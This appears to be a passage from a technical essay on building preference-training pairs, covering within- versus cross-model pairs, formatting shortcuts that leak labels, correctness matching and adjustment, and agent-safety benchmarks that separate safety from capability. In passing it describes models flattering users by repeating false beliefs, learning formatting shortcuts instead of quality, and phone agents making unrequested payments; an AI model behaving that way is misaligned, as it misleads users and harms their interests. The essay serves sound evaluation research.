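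$$q_A - q_B = (m_A - m_B) + (e_A - e_B).$$

In a cross-model pair, the first bracket is the difference between the models. If one model is clearly stronger, this difference has the same sign on most prompts, so it remains after luck averages out over thousands of comparisons. In a within-model pair, both answers have the same $m$, so the first bracket is zero and no number of votes on such pairs can show that one model is better than another.

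Two answers from the same model still differ by luck, which can decide whether an answer is right. If a model solves a problem on 75% of its attempts, exactly one of two independent answers is right 37.5% of the time (2 × 0.75 × 0.25). When a rater picks the right one, the label records a difference in correctness, and training on it can make the model more reliable. The share is smaller if 75% is an average across problems, some of which the model always solves and others it never solves. Ratings of within-model pairs therefore can't be used to rank models, but a training set built from them can still contain information about capability.

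### How published recipes draw their pairs

Bai and colleagues used both kinds of pair. According to *DCRM* (2025), a study of what makes a good training pair, the original DPO paper proposed taking both answers from the model about to be trained, while other early DPO work took them from different people or models. *DCRM* also lists Geng and colleagues' shortcut of always labelling the stronger model's answer as better.

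*Tulu 3* (2024) mostly compared answers from other models. For prompts that its developers had already used in supervised finetuning, the final mix had 96,911 comparisons between other models' answers and 19,444 that included answers from the model being trained. GPT-4o scored the answers, so a label could favor an answer from a model that was usually weaker.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, describes a simpler rule. For the Think version, which reasons at length before answering, the developers took every chosen answer from Qwen3 32B and every rejected one from Qwen3 0.6B, which has about a fiftieth as many parameters. No person or judge model compared the answers. For the Instruct version, which answers directly, they combined such pairs with others that a language model had judged.

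The developers wanted capability from these pairs. They write that earlier work had used preference training mainly to align models with human values and preferences, and that they treat it as a way to raise capability beyond what imitation can achieve. Imitating more of Qwen3 32B's reasoning had made their model worse. Preferring that reasoning to the much weaker model's improved most of the scores here:

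| Benchmark | Think 7B, before | after | Instruct 3.1 32B, before | after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2025 (competition maths) | 57.6 | 62.7 | 8.2 | 23.3 |
| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 67.8 | 75.1 | 35.4 | 49.6 |
| GPQA (graduate-level science) | 45.8 | 48.6 | 41.3 | 47.9 |
| MMLU (academic knowledge) | 74.9 | 74.8 | 79.0 | 81.9 |
| IFEval (following instructions) | 77.9 | 75.9 | 87.7 | 87.3 |
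| AlpacaEval 2 (chat, judged by a model) | 43.9 | 50.6 | 42.2 | 69.7 |
| Safety tests | 65.8 | 67.7 | 92.1 | 88.9 |

The Think model also solved more AIME problems when it had up to 32 attempts at each, so the training did more than make it reliable on problems it could already solve. The labels reflected which model was stronger, not human ratings, but the results show how much capability a developer can get from cross-model pairs by choosing the models for that purpose.

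Some recent training methods use the trained model's own answers instead. *CroCo* (2026), a method for training multilingual models, tested both sources on EuroLLM-9B. With pairs of its own answers, the model beat its starting version in 10 of 14 settings. With pairs from another model, the gains were at most 1.7 points and often close to zero. A team that switches to within-model pairs to avoid making its model more capable may therefore train it more effectively.

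### When the source gives the label away

Two models also differ in habits unrelated to quality. Curci, Simonazzi and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Limits of the Delta Learning Hypothesis*, worked out what happens when one model writes every chosen answer and another writes every rejected one. If the first model shows some feature in a share $p_c$ of its answers and the second in a share $p_r$, a guess based on that feature alone matches the label with accuracy

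$$\frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{2}\,|p_c - p_r|.$$

Suppose the larger model uses headings in 90% of its answers and the smaller in 30%. Someone who sees only whether each answer has headings, and guesses at random when the two answers don't differ, identifies the chosen answer 80% of the time. If the larger model is right on 75% of prompts and the smaller on 40%, someone who sees only whether each answer is correct identifies the chosen one 67.5% of the time. Headings then predict the label better than correctness does, and the model in training may learn headings. Collecting more pairs doesn't help, because the two models still use headings at different rates.

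A check across the whole dataset can miss a difference in style that varies by subject. If the larger model uses more headings than the smaller one in mathematics and fewer in programming, the differences may cancel overall, but headings still predict the label within each subject.

Curci and colleagues found large differences of this kind. Gemma 2 27B wrote a longer answer than Gemma 2 9B in 87% of pairs. OLMo 2 7B and OLMo 2 1B hardly differed in length, but formatting can give a pair away even then. On school maths problems, a simple classifier that saw only features such as bold text and hash marks separated chosen from rejected answers with an AUROC of 0.83 for one pair of OLMo 2 models, and perfectly for another pair of models. (AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a random chosen answer above a random rejected one, so 0.5 is guessing.)

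The researchers then trained a small OLMo 2 model on the same prompts with different answers. The original data, with answers from many models and labels from a language-model judge, raised the model's average score on four benchmarks by 4.8 points. Data from fixed pairs of models lowered it by 0.14 points on average. These datasets differed in how they were labelled as well as in their answers. A cleaner test used no judge and drew the answers from nine models of known strength instead of two. Compared with fixed pairs, this raised the average score of three of the four models trained, but only by 0.4 to 1.2 points, and the results stayed well below those from the judged data.

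*AIR* (2025), a study of how to build preference datasets, supports the same conclusion. Half of its answers came from the model being trained and half from other models. Performance dropped substantially when all the chosen answers came from one source and all the rejected answers came from the other, regardless of which source was chosen. The study suggests that the model had learned a shortcut.

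Geng and colleagues got good results from a fixed pair of models. For example, a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2 model averaged 55.0 with their Qwen 2.5 pairs and 54.8 with the original judged data. Curci and colleagues did not list those two Qwen models among their pairs. Whether a fixed pair works probably depends on the two models' tendencies.

### An invented example

Suppose raters compare models X and Y on 1,000 prompts with known answers. Only X is right on 450, only Y is right on 100, and on the other 450 both are right or both are wrong. When exactly one model is right, raters prefer its answer 90% of the time. Otherwise, they prefer each model's answer half the time.

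| Which answer is right | Prompts | X wins | Y wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only X's | 450 | 405 | 45 |
| Only Y's | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| Both or neither | 450 | 225 | 225 |
| Total | 1,000 | 640 | 360 |

X wins 64% of comparisons, a lead of 100 Elo points. Correctness explains the whole lead, because the raters have no preference between the models when their answers are equally correct.

Training on these labels could still teach X's habits. If X always uses headings and Y never does, the answer with headings wins 64% of the time, even though these raters don't care about headings. Within-model pairs would remove this accidental link. Both answers would come from the same model, so answers with headings would win more often only if raters liked headings or if better answers tended to have them.

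### Keeping pairs with equal correctness

The team could keep only the 450 prompts on which the answers are equally correct. X would win 225 of them, so its lead would disappear. If a program can check the answers, the team can filter the pairs before paying any raters, so it pays only to generate and check the pairs it discards.

Generating more answers per prompt makes matches easier to find, because among any three answers marked right or wrong, at least two must have the same mark. *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) proposes generating many answers to each prompt, then spending the labelling budget on the most informative pairs. A team that wants its labels to carry less information about capability could also generate many answers, but choose pairs of equally correct ones.

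Matching on a right-or-wrong mark doesn't remove every difference in capability, because the mark is coarse. One right answer may explain the method better than another, and one wrong answer may contain a slip in the last line while another is nonsense. The mark can also be mistaken. Suppose the program can't read some answer formats, and marks the two answers as equally correct in a fifth of the pairs where only one is right. The matched set then has 560 pairs, and X wins 308 of them, or 55%. X would have a lead of about 35 points, which would look like a preference for something other than correctness.

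Pairs of wrong answers are also risky to train on. If a rater doesn't know that both are wrong and picks the more convincing one, training on that label rewards a convincing mistake. For a usefulness question, it is safer to drop these pairs. In the example, if both models are wrong on 150 prompts, 300 pairs remain.

The same pairs may be the most valuable ones for a question about honesty. When one answer admits ignorance and the other invents a figure, neither gives the right answer, but dropping all such pairs would remove the difference the team wants raters to judge. Matching also discards every pair in which one model admits ignorance and the other answers correctly, so the team can't learn whether raters penalise the admission.

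### Giving raters a reference answer

Raters who are given the correct answer make fewer mistakes about facts. If the team still asks them which answer is more useful, their ratings depend more on capability. For example, if only one of the two answers is right and it wins 98% of the time instead of 90%, X wins 441 + 2 + 225 = 668 comparisons, and its lead grows from 100 to about 120 points.

A reference answer helps separate the two only if the team also changes what raters do with it. Raters could mark each answer right or wrong before choosing between them, which would give the team the marks it needs for matching. Or the team could list each answer's errors and ask raters to disregard them. If raters disregarded them perfectly, X and Y would split all 1,000 comparisons evenly and the team wouldn't have to discard any. In practice, a rater who knows an answer is wrong may still think less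 of its tone or honesty, as with the halo effect.

References work best for questions with one right answer. If a user asks how to handle a difficult conversation with a colleague, a good reply may differ greatly from the reference, and raters may mark it down for that. The ratings would then reflect similarity to the reference writer's preferences instead of real differences in quality.

### Adding capability to the regression

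The team could instead keep every comparison and add a term for correctness to the Bradley-Terry model, much as style control adds terms for length and formatting. Let $c$ be 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(s_A - s_B + \delta(c_A - c_B))}}.$$

In the example, the results fit exactly when $\delta$ is $\ln 9$, or about 2.2, and X and Y have equal scores. X then has a 90% chance of winning when only X is right, 10% when only Y is right, and 50% otherwise. X's lead falls from 100 points to zero, and the team doesn't have to discard 550 votes. If X had instead won 60% of the comparisons between equally correct answers, and the same lead had applied to the other comparisons, about 70 points would have remained. Those points could come from better manners, greater honesty or longer answers, and the regression can't distinguish between them.

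This requires a correctness mark for each answer. One capability score per model, such as a benchmark average, can't replace these marks in the regression. Each model already has a free score $s$, which can absorb any multiple of its capability score without changing any prediction, so the votes can't determine $\delta$. To use capability scores, the team has to estimate $s$ for each model first, and then check across many models how far each $s$ lies above or below what the model's capability predicts. This is impossible with two models, because a straight line always fits two points.

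The adjustment removes too much when correctness depends on the quality the team wants to measure. Suppose Y is often wrong because it repeats users' false beliefs, while X corrects them. The regression would attribute X's wins on those prompts to correctness, although X won them by not flattering users. A team that wants to reward this behaviour shouldn't adjust for the correctness it produces. It could instead measure capability on separate questions that don't invite flattery.

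### The same problem in tests of AI agents

Two studies from 2026 separate safety from capability in AI agents, which act through tools or apps. Programs and language models scored the agents rather than people, but the studies' methods and difficulties also apply to human ratings.

Wang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Safety, or Just Capability?*, tested up to 22 models on four benchmarks of agent safety. They measured capability by averaging standardised results on MMLU and GPQA. To adjust for it, they ranked the models on capability, safety and another outcome, used the capability ranks to predict the other two sets of ranks, and correlated the errors in the two sets of predictions.

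Capability correlated at 0.60 with success at simulated retail tasks. After the adjustment, none of the three safety benchmarks with enough models correlated detectably with that success. The study could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.62 or more, so moderate ones may exist. The score on AgentHarm, which tests whether agents carry out harmful tasks, still correlated at 0.72 with resistance to jailbreaks. Capability can't easily explain that correlation, but it is partly to be expected because both tests measure compliance with harmful requests.

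The adjustment covers only what MMLU and GPQA measure. Wang and colleagues point out that these benchmarks test knowledge and leave out planning and tool use. This matters for AgentHarm because it counts a failed attempt at harm as safe. Of the 18 models that completed all three main benchmarks, Llama 3.1 8B had the best AgentHarm score (0.89) and the second-lowest GPQA score. It may have refused the harmful tasks or tried them and failed.

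The number of models also matters. Across seven models, AgentHarm scores had a correlation of −0.64 with the ability to recognise harmless behaviour, which looked like a trade-off, but across 18 models the correlation was 0.02. A team that adjusts human ratings for capability across five or ten models could easily find a false relationship or miss a real one.

In *Safe, or Simply Incapable?*, Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) addressed the problem of failed attempts. They collected 700 moments from real phone use when an agent's next action could do harm, such as when a payment screen appears but the user has only asked for a song. The agent can take the safe action (ask the user before paying), take the unsafe one (pay), or do nothing useful, for example by tapping an empty part of the screen. A test that records only harm counts the safe action and the useless one as the same.

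| Agent | General phone tasks completed | Safe action | Unsafe action | Nothing useful | Safe share of useful actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 53.0% | 57.9% | 7.9% | 34.2% | 88.0% |
| Kimi 2.5 | 48.7% | 37.3% | 24.6% | 38.2% | 60.3% |
| MAI-UI 8B | 48.7% | 17.4% | 28.5% | 54.1% | 37.9% |
| AutoGLM 9B | 26.7% | 19.0% | 9.5% | 71.5% | 66.7% |

AutoGLM avoided the unsafe action 90.5% of the time, nearly as often as Claude, but it took the safe action in only 19.0% of cases. When the researchers hid the screen from several agents on a subset of cases, the average rate of unsafe actions fell from 13.0% to 4.1%, because the agents mostly did nothing useful. Kimi and MAI-UI can be compared at equal capability because they completed the same share of ordinary tasks, and Kimi chose the safe action far more often.

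Across eight agents, performance on ordinary tasks correlated at 0.906 with doing anything useful at a risky moment, but at only 0.239 with the safe share of useful actions. Tang and colleagues conclude that capability doesn't reliably predict safe choices. With eight agents, the 95% interval for 0.239 runs from about −0.56 to 0.81, so the data are also compatible with a strong link. The last column of the table also leaves out different cases for each agent. AutoGLM's 66.7% comes from the 28.5% of cases in which it did something useful, and those may have been the easy ones. Matched pairs of answers have the same weakness, since the prompts left after matching may not resemble the ones users send.

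People who rate answers for harm could use the same three categories, marking each answer as safe, harmful or useless before choosing between them. The team could then see how many of a model's wins came from answers that engaged with the request.

### What to report, and what it costs

Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate their advice to measure capability and safety together with image classifiers. They plot how well ordinary models detect unusual inputs against how accurate the models are in general. The two rise together, so a new method counts as progress on safety only if it does better than its accuracy would predict. The authors of a preference dataset could make the same plot for honesty or harmlessness. They should also publish enough for other people to repeat the analysis:

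- They should name the models that wrote the answers, with versions and sampling settings, and record the source of every answer.
- They should state how they paired the answers, including which pairs they discarded and how many.
- They should print the instructions in full, with any reference answers, and describe the raters' expertise and the time they had.
- They should report results before and after training on the labels, both for the target quality and for general benchmarks such as MMLU.

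Researchers could also report how well simple facts predict the labels. In the invented example, guessing by the model's name predicts 64% of the labels, and guessing by correctness predicts 72%. After the pairs are matched, both figures fall to 50%. With these figures, readers could tell how much information about capability the labels carry without training a model on them.

All these remedies have drawbacks. Matched answers are more alike, so raters will see more ties and agree less often. If raters prefer the more honest of two equally correct answers only 55% of the time, the team needs about 385 such pairs to distinguish this from an even split. At the matching rate in the example, the team would have to generate and check about 850 pairs to get that many. References are more expensive. If an expert on $60 an hour takes ten minutes to write one, each prompt costs $10 before any rating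 begins, though several pairs can share a reference.

The largest drawback of removing correctness from the labels may be a less helpful model, since the labels would no longer train it to give correct answers. In *Olmo 3*, preference training raised the smaller Instruct model's score on a test of competition mathematics from 65.1 to 79.6, and few companies would give up that gain. Training on automatic checks could recover some of it, but for advice or long reports, the raters' preference for the better answer may be the only signal the developer has.
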